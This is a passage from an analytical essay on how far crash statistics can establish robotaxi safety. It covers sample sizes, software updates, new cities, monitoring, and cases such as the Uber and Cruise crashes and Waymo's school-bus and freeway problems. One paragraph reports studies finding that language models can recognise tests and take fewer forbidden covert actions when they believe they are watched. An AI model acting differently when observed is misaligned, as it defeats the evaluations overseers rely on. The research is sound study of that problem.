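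The calculation is much less reassuring if the fleet's death rate doubles while its injury rate stays normal. This could happen if the cars avoided most ordinary collisions but occasionally failed to brake at all at high speed. The company could not detect the problem by counting injuries, so it would have to count deaths. For the same 90 percent chance of detection, it would need about 1.1 billion miles of driving, in which its cars would kill about 26 people, 13 more than human drivers would have. A smaller fleet would take longer to drive those miles but would kill just as many people before the company detected the problem.

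Counting serious injuries as well as deaths could give an earlier warning. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury or fatal crashes per million miles, a doubling of that rate would become apparent after about 62 million miles and 26 such crashes. But this works only if the fault also causes serious injuries that people survive. A staged release would reveal a fault that almost always kills only through deaths, so the company would have to look for such a fault in simulations, track tests and near misses.

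## Whether a past record holds for new software, new places and larger fleets

A company can learn about the next stage of a staged release from the last one only if the two are similar. This is the sampling premise again, which requires the failure rate to stay the same between the test period and later use (stationarity). That rate depends on which situations make the car fail, *I*(*x*), and how often each situation comes up, *Op*(*x*). A software update changes *I*, and a new city, a freeway or a snowfall changes *Op*.

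### What can change

New hardware can change *I* too. In October 2026 Waymo announced that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would soon carry riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. Even with identical software, a car with different brakes or sensors may fail in different situations.

*Op* can change even on the same streets, because people may start stepping out in front of robotaxis once they learn that the cars always brake.

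A small change in *Op* does limited damage. If no situation becomes more than *r* times as common as it was in the test, then

new failure rate = ∫ *I*(*x*) · *Op*_new(*x*) d*x* ≤ *r* · ∫ *I*(*x*) · *Op*_old(*x*) d*x*,

so the failure rate can rise by a factor of *r* at most. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human benchmark is 3.77, which is 5.6 times as many. The cars would therefore stay below that benchmark after any change that made no situation more than 5.6 times as common. The record on deaths has no such margin, because its upper bound is already slightly above the human rate.

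Expanding a fleet can raise the injury rate enough to eliminate its safety margin. If a company puts ten times as many cars on the same streets, each car will meet other robotaxis about ten times as often per mile. A fault that appears only when two robotaxis meet on a narrow street would cause about ten times as many crashes per mile as it did in the test.

The inequality doesn't cover situations that were missing from the test. Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, and it leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven few miles on them. But it plans to open in Toronto in 2028, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*. Suppose a tenth of a fleet's miles were on snow and its rate elsewhere stayed at 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its overall rate would not reach the present benchmark until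 the cars had almost 32 injury crashes per million snowy miles, 47 times their present rate. That is reassuring about the yearly total of crashes, but it doesn't show that a ride on a snowy day would be safe.

Sampling is harder still for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, because some can tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. The best model would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that models were less likely to take forbidden covert actions when they believed they were being tested.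 If failure depends on that belief, even a representative set of tasks can give the wrong failure rate. Waymo's rider-only miles avoid this problem because they come from real use.

### "Proven in use"

Engineers argued about this question long before robotaxis existed. A company that wants to use an existing program in a safety system may argue that years of trouble-free service make the program "proven in use". IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, contains guidelines for such claims.

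Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, think most of these claims fail. They describe a client whose operating system has run for 100 million hours without a failure of the function in question. The requirement is fewer than one failure in ten million hours, for which the rule of three asks for only 30 million. But the calculation is valid only under conditions that the client has not checked:

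- the future inputs have the same distribution as the past ones;
- the chance of failure stays constant;
- somebody noticed and recorded every failure;
- the program's response depends on its current input, with nothing left in memory from earlier runs.

A particular combination of inputs can switch some programs into a maintenance mode, for example, in which they stop doing their normal job. The service record will not cover that mode if the old application never produced the combination. If the new application occasionally does, the program will fail, even though its inputs are otherwise identical to the old ones. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on satellite navigation signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a jammer.

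Past miles can represent future ones if both come from the same distribution, just as an opinion poll can represent voters it never interviewed. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore go too far when they also argue that the exact input sequences of the past would have to recur, and that how anyone could show this "remains a mystery". Their maintenance-mode example is much harder to answer, because a situation that never came up in the record can cause failures however long the record is.

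### Treating every release as a new system

The strictest way to handle software updates is to discard the old miles whenever the software changes. Waymo (2026) reported in June that it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. The table shows what the miles driven on a single release could establish at that pace, if the whole fleet ran that release from the first day. The last column is the chance that a release exactly as good as Waymo's record so far would pass.

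| Claim about the release, at 95% confidence | Test | Time needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark | 3 million miles with at most 5 | Under a week | 98% |
| Fewer serious-injury or fatal crashes | 14.3 million miles with none | 3.6 weeks | 85% |
| Fewer fatal crashes | 136 million miles with none | 34 weeks | 37% |

This rule is workable for injuries but not for deaths, because a company that replaced its software every two months would never finish the test for deaths.

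In its published results, Waymo instead pools every rider-only mile since it began. It argues that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total anyway because the fleet has grown. It adds that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine systems from several manufacturers. These are good reasons to pool miles when measuring what Waymo's cars have done so far. As Waymo itself says, whether the next release is safe is a separate question, and the company relies on its safety framework and safety case to answer it.

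Pooling can also hide a recent change. If the injury rate had been 0.71 per million miles for the first 220.6 million miles and had then doubled for the next 50.7 million, the pooled rate would have risen only to 0.84.

### Giving old miles partial credit

Most assessors will want something in between. Salako and Muhammad cite papers from 2022 and 2024 on using a system's operation before a change to judge it afterwards. The simplest version of the idea needs two judgements, one that the old software met the target and another that the new software is no worse. Whatever the connection between them,

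P(new software meets the target) ≥ P(old software met it) + P(new is no worse) − 1.

An assessor who is 95 percent sure that the old software met the safety target, and 99 percent sure that an update did no harm, can be at least 94 percent sure that the new software meets the target. After ten such updates, that minimum falls to 85 percent, and after twenty it falls to 75 percent. This is the worst case, and further miles driven can restore some confidence. But a company that updates often needs very strong evidence that each update did no harm.

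Change analysis can provide some evidence of whether a past record holds for new software. Engineers list what they altered and work out what it could affect. If they only increased the distance the car keeps from the vehicle ahead, they can trace the consequences through the code. But retraining a network may alter millions of weights, and nobody can confine the effects to one kind of scene.

Regression tests are more useful in that case. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same recorded drives and look for any that only the new version fails. If they replay 100,000 representative recordings, each a mile long, and find no new failures, the upper bound on the rate of new failures is 30 per million miles, about 45 times Waymo's injury-crash rate. Lowering the bound to Waymo's rate would take 4.5 million recordings, which a company with Waymo's mileage could plausibly collect, but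 lowering it to the human rate of fatal crashes would take 136 million. The recordings would also need to contain the new conditions, since drives on city streets cannot show how an update behaves on a freeway.

### Results by city

Insurers setting a price for a new city face the same choice between pooling data from other cities and starting again. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Doyeon Jang analysed 648 Waymo crashes listed in federal reports between June 2025 and April 2026, most of them presumably minor. To test pooling, Jang left out one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. A single pooled rate predicted crashes far less accurately than models that let the rate vary by city.

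Part of that difference may come from the mileage estimates. Waymo doesn't publish monthly mileage, so Jang divided an estimated 116 million miles among the cities according to their shares of Waymo's lifetime total. This method underestimates mileage in cities where the fleet had recently grown. The last column of the table instead uses each city's share of the miles Waymo added from January to March 2026.

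| | Reported crashes | Per million miles, Jang's estimate | Per million miles, with recent mileage shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 7.2 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 4.3 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 5.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 5.6 |

With the recent shares, the highest rate is 1.7 times the lowest instead of 3.5 times. Pooling is still inaccurate, because an insurer who pooled data from the other three cities would expect 188 crashes in Phoenix, where there were 134.

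Actuaries handle this with a credibility weight *Z* between 0 and 1:

estimate = *Z* · (city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) · (overall rate).

Jang calculates a weight of 0.46 for Phoenix, which changes the Phoenix estimate from 2.90 to 4.37. The weight for Austin, which had far fewer miles, is only 0.12. The same formula could combine a new release's record with that of its predecessors. But the reports in Jang's data distinguish only three combinations of vehicle generation and software version over almost a year, and Waymo's public downloads give mileage by place rather than by version. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a crash rate for each release.

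The predictions are very imprecise for a city without any Waymo miles. Jang's 95 percent interval for Miami is 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver are all below 1.2, well under the rate in any city where the cars already drive, so the model's method is more convincing than its forecasts.

### Has Waymo's rate stayed stable?

Waymo's safety page reports lifetime totals, but subtracting one edition's totals from the next's gives a rate for each quarter. The crash counts are the published rates multiplied by mileage, using the editions that run to December, March and June. The table covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and leaves out Atlanta because Waymo added it only in 2026.

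| | Rider-only miles | Injury crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2025 | 170.7 million | 122 | 0.71 |
| January to March 2026 | 44.5 million | 29 | 0.65 |
| April to June 2026 | 47.5 million | 25 | 0.53 |

The rate for the first half of 2026 is 18 percent lower than the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval from 40 percent lower to 13 percent higher. Chance could explain the fall, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a large rise. The mix of cities does not explain the fall, since Los Angeles, which has the highest injury rate of the four, made up a larger share of the new miles than of the old ones. Late injury reports could still raise the 2026 rate. The number of serious-injury crashes stayed at three while the fleet added about 100 million miles, although Waymo may still be waiting for some police reports.

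In June, Waymo called this consistency the most notable feature of its results, because its cars had meanwhile begun serving more airports and a larger area around San Francisco. Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher whom the company quotes, also thinks similar results across locations strengthen the conclusions. They do strengthen the conclusions about injuries on ordinary streets.

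Comparing rates over a longer period is harder. The rate seems to have risen since Waymo's first large study, which found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, but that figure rests on only three crashes and is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.2. In October 2024, Waymo also began counting crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which its earlier method had left out. Measuring a trend requires applying one definition to the whole period.

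### The freeway recall

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). This extended its operational design domain (ODD) to roads that its published safety comparison did not cover.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives Waymo's account of what followed. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its operations handled planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Some of the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The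 committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all had the defect. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo started installing it on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Riders could take freeway rides again from 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

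SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that nobody died or was hurt, though one passenger described feeling "utterly helpless" as his car sped through the cones. The episode shows how little Waymo's record on city streets could reveal about freeways. It does not contradict that record, and Waymo kept its cars running on city streets throughout. The April restrictions did not prevent the May events, which suggests that the company had at first found only part of the problem.

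The events also came in clusters, which makes it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Suppose no car had entered a construction zone in the 34 days between 25 June and 29 July, with as much freeway driving as before. The 13 earlier events happened on only three days in a 38-day period. If all 13 had been independent, the chance of 34 days without an event, assuming no improvement, would be about one in 100,000. If each of the three days counts as one event instead, the chance is 7 percent, and the 34 days would be only modest evidence that the repair worked.

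A company can also respond to a fault by changing where its cars drive. In another recall that spring, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). While it worked on a permanent remedy, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to NHTSA. These changes lower *Op* for floods in the formula but leave *I* unchanged.

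### How soon monitoring would notice

A lifetime average changes slowly when the injury rate rises, so a company that wants to detect the rise needs a method that limits the influence of earlier safe miles. One such method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. To watch for a doubling of the injury rate, the company keeps a running score that rises by ln 2, or 0.69, with each injury crash and falls by 0.67 with each million miles. The score never goes below zero, so a good year cannot offset a bad month that comes after it.

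At 4 million miles a week and the present crash rate, the score tends to fall by about 0.8 a week. If the rate doubled, the score would rise by about 1.0 a week. An alarm set at 5 would sound roughly five weeks after the doubling, and there would be less than one false alarm a year on average.

A fixed count is slower but makes it easier to compare different kinds of crash. If the company expects 20 crashes over some distance and raises the alarm at 32, it has a 0.8 percent chance of a false alarm and a 91 percent chance of detecting a doubling. To detect a tenfold rise, it can use a distance over which it expects 0.7 crashes and raise the alarm at four. The table converts these distances into time for a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week.

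| | Present rate per million miles | Time to detect a doubling | Time to detect a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash in the federal reports | 5.59 | 6 days | 5 hours |
| Injury crash | 0.67 | 7 weeks | 2 days |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 17 weeks | 4 days |
| Serious-injury or fatal crash | 0.011 | 9 years | 16 weeks |
| Fatal crash | 0.007 | 13 years | 24 weeks |

Reporting delays would lengthen all of these times, and fleet growth would shorten them. The last two rows are rough because their present rates are based on three and two crashes, respectively. Even so, a change that doubled deaths without affecting injuries would go unnoticed for years, during which the cars would be in about 20 extra fatal crashes. Faults confined to one place also take longer to find. If only a tenth of the miles are driven in the affected city, a doubling there takes ten times as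 long to detect, even if the company tracks that city separately.

Crash counts would have been a poor way to find the construction-zone fault. When Waymo recalled its cars, federal data listed four incidents on or near freeways around Phoenix, none involving a construction zone, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*. The company noticed the fault because it was monitoring its cars' behavior as well as their crashes. Its committee began reviewing the Phoenix events the day after five cars drove past the closure signs.

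## What crash rates leave out

Crash reports did not reveal the construction-zone fault, which casts doubt on the premise that the test counts the failures that matter. A crash rate may reveal a fault only after someone has died. It also leaves out what a car does after a crash, dangerous driving that causes no crash, and whether a fleet's failures happen one at a time or all at once.

### A pedestrian the software did not expect

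On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. At 44 miles an hour, the car could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared. But the software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and later as a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could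 not tell that she was crossing the road. Its designers also had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. Uber also did not let it brake hard if that would make a collision less severe but not prevent it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at about 18 miles an hour.

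The operator was looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, while her phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety procedures as a contributing factor.

Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. By the rule of three, that many miles without a death shows only, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is below about 540 per 100 million miles, which is some 450 times the human rate. Over the previous 18 months, Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving itself, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber, which made other drivers look like the main problem. But these results reflect the car and its operator together, and operators said that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks.

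A cheap track test could have found the fault. Uber was already using motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and it could have tested the software on the same dummies without an operator intervening. After the crash, a British research group moved a dummy with a bicycle across the path of an ordinary Volvo of the same model. The Volvo's standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off in its test cars, either prevented the collision or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

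Uber then changed the software to account for jaywalkers and to keep the record of an object's movements after reclassifying it. The company also removed the one-second delay, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second employee in each car. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

### What a car does after a crash

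On 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco walked into a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in the path of a Nissan. The Nissan hit her, threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane and drove away. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

The Cruise could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, but it reacted too late and ran over her. It stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and a twentieth of a second later the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. It stopped again because its wheels were slipping, and it never detected that someone was underneath.

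Investigators found no broken part or software malfunction, so this was the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 addresses. Cruise had designed its cars to move out of traffic after many types of collision. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged that choice.

An injury-crash count would include this event once, whether or not the car dragged the woman. A count of at-fault crashes might leave it out, because the Nissan's driver caused the first collision. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. A law firm's review, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the next day. Cruise planned to rely on a video to inform them, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it clearly.

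The recall covered software dating back to October 2021, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, so the fault may have been present for almost two years. Cruise told NHTSA that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95 percent chance of even one such collision. Even at a rate of one every 10 million miles, a fleet with this fault and no others would have fewer than half as many serious crashes as Waymo's benchmark for human drivers predicts.

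A tester could start a simulation or track test with a dummy already under the car and check that the car stayed still. The tester did not need to foresee how a person might end up there, so this test was possible even though some Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a crash an "insane hypothetical".

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and updated the software in its supervised test cars, according to NHTSA. California suspended the company's driverless permits, and Cruise eventually shut down its service. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for a remote employee to look before it moves.

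### Passing stopped school buses

American drivers must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In Austin, Waymo's cars illegally passed such buses at least 19 times in the first months of the 2025–26 school year, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). A lawyer for the school district said that one car passed a bus while a student was still in the road. None of the cars hit anyone, so the violations don't appear in any crash rate.

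Waymo's published record gave little warning that its cars would illegally pass stopped school buses, since they had significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark. Waymo's safety case includes compliance with traffic law, but the company doesn't publish the results. These violations are much easier to measure than a rare crash, because Waymo says its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If 3,000 of those buses each week were stopped with their lights flashing, ten weeks without a violation would show, at 95 percent confidence, that the cars illegally pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000.

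Waymo says it finished updating its software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall in December. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that Waymo had at least two dozen school bus violations in Austin by late January, including at least four since the update.

In one of the later cases, on 12 January, a remote employee, rather than the driving software, made the main mistake. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the car stopped and sent the employee the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee answered no, and the car drove past the bus. A tester checking only the software could have counted the stop as a success. To find this failure, the tester would also have to check the remote staff's answers.

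In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny (2026), a blog that cites NHTSA's filing, reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. The update may still have reduced violations. If they had occurred at a steady rate for three months of school and at half that rate for the next eight, most would still have come after the change. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, though police may not cite every violation.

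Waymo has had trouble with another repair. California ordered the company's cars off its freeways in November 2026 after new encounters with construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

### A fleet that stops together

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote employee for confirmation first. Waymo said its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that replies were slow and the waiting cars added to the congestion (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

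CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that city officials heard of 63 cases of Waymos stopped in intersections, and that the company had about 70 remote staff on duty for its whole fleet. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from reaching an active fire, according to Mass Transit (2026). Waymo paused its service at 6 p.m. and resumed the next day.

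A test of one car at one dark traffic signal would probably have been reassuring. Suppose a remote employee takes 30 seconds to answer each request, so 70 employees can answer 140 requests a minute. If 2,500 cars each ask once an hour, they make about 42 requests a minute, and the staff can keep up. If 400 of those cars start asking every two minutes, the total rises to 235 a minute, and cars have to wait in the road. Waymo could have found this limit by simulating a blackout across the whole district, with the remote staff taking part.

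Waymo said its confirmation process dated from the early days of its service, and it promised to learn from the outage. State regulators said they were looking into it, and the motor vehicle department was drafting rules for remote operators. Groups of cars have been stuck since then. Dozens were stranded in traffic after fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. In November, several stalled on flooded streets (Slashdot, 2026).

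An average failure rate does not show whether a fleet's cars fail separately or together. Two 1,000-car fleets could have the same average of one stall a day. In one, each car has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any day. In the other, a particular event stops every car at once on one day in 1,000, on average, and no car stalls otherwise.

| | Cars fail separately | Cars fail together |
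|---|---|---|
| Average number of stalls per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a whole year without a stall | Practically zero | 69% |
| Worst day in ten years | Probably 6 stalls | Almost certainly 1,000 stalls |

Real fleets lie somewhere in between. If *N* cars each fail on a given day with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two cars' failures is *ρ*, the variance of the daily total is

*N* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · [1 + (*N* − 1) · *ρ*].

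Cars that run the same software share its flaws, so their failures are correlated. Shared maps, phone networks and remote staff can add to the correlation. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, a correlation of only 0.01 between any two cars' failures makes the variance of the total number of failures 11 times as large as it would be if the failures were independent.

A larger fleet drives more miles in a year but doesn't encounter more citywide power cuts, so mileage is a poor measure of how thoroughly the fleet has been tested against them. By the rule of three, a year without a failure during a citywide power cut shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once every four months, whether the fleet has 100 cars or 10,000.

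### A higher risk for a small group

If the risk rises only for a small group, the overall crash rate may hardly change. Suppose 0.5 percent of human drivers' injury crashes injure someone in a wheelchair. At Waymo's benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, that is about 1.9 such crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet that injured wheelchair users at three times that rate, but had 0.67 other injury crashes per million miles, would still have a total rate 81 percent below the benchmark.

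The test would need about 210 million miles to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a tripled risk, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Over that distance, human drivers would have about four such crashes and the fleet would have about 12. If the risk had only doubled, the test would need about 690 million miles. The test would also work only if crash reports recorded whether the victim used a wheelchair.

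Children are a larger group, but a result for "pedestrians" combines them with adults. In the Santa Monica case that Land Line describes, a Waymo hit a student who ran out from between two cars, and she had minor injuries. One crash cannot show whether Waymo's cars are more or less dangerous to children than human drivers. Companies can learn more quickly from detection tests, because they can record as many encounters with a small group as with a large one.

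### The reply from the crash record

People who rely on crash records can answer that these incidents attract attention because robots were involved, and that human drivers do the same things every day. The cases themselves offer some support for this. A hit-and-run driver struck the woman in San Francisco before the Cruise did. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus on 12 January, and only one was a Waymo. Waymo also points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year, and says it is confident that its cars are safer around buses.

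That claim looks doubtful when violations are counted per mile. Waymo's two dozen violations in about half a school year would be about 50 in a full one, or 0.5 percent of the human total. By June 2026, its cars had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin in total. At the national average, the city's roughly one million residents drive about 10 billion miles a year. Even if Waymo had driven all its Austin miles in one year, they would be only about 0.2 percent of the residents' miles. So its cars probably passed stopped buses more often per mile than human drivers did. The comparison is rough, partly because people do much of their driving on freeways, where school buses don't stop to pick up children.

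The stronger reply is that total harm is what counts. Nobody was hurt in the Austin violations, and by Waymo's own benchmark its cars have avoided roughly 840 injury crashes, which would outweigh a great many blocked intersections. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars reduce many of the risks of human driving but also create new problems for emergency services.

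The Uber and Cruise cases are weak evidence against this reply, because neither fleet had a long and excellent crash record that a hidden fault later contradicted. Uber's fleet had driven far too little to support any claim about deaths, and Cruise's driverless cars had a much worse crash rate than Waymo's. The two cases do show that a simple test can find a fault that would take millions of miles to appear on the road.

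The school-bus violations and the power cut are better evidence because they involve the company with the best published record. They don't cancel its reduction in injuries, but they show that the reduction doesn't measure total harm. If a robotaxi delays a fire engine and people are hurt as a result, their injuries are part of that total, but no crash report will include them. Sixty-three cars stalled during a blackout can also do more harm than the same number spread over a year, because they obstruct the city when its emergency services are busiest.

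A single incident is more informative about robotaxis than about human drivers, because robotaxis share software. If one robotaxi drives past a school bus, every car with the same software may do the same in that situation, whereas one person's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it. One incident cannot show how often a fault causes harm, but it can justify checking the whole fleet. Shared software also makes faults easier to correct, since one successful update can fix thousands of cars, while human drivers cannot all be retrained at once.
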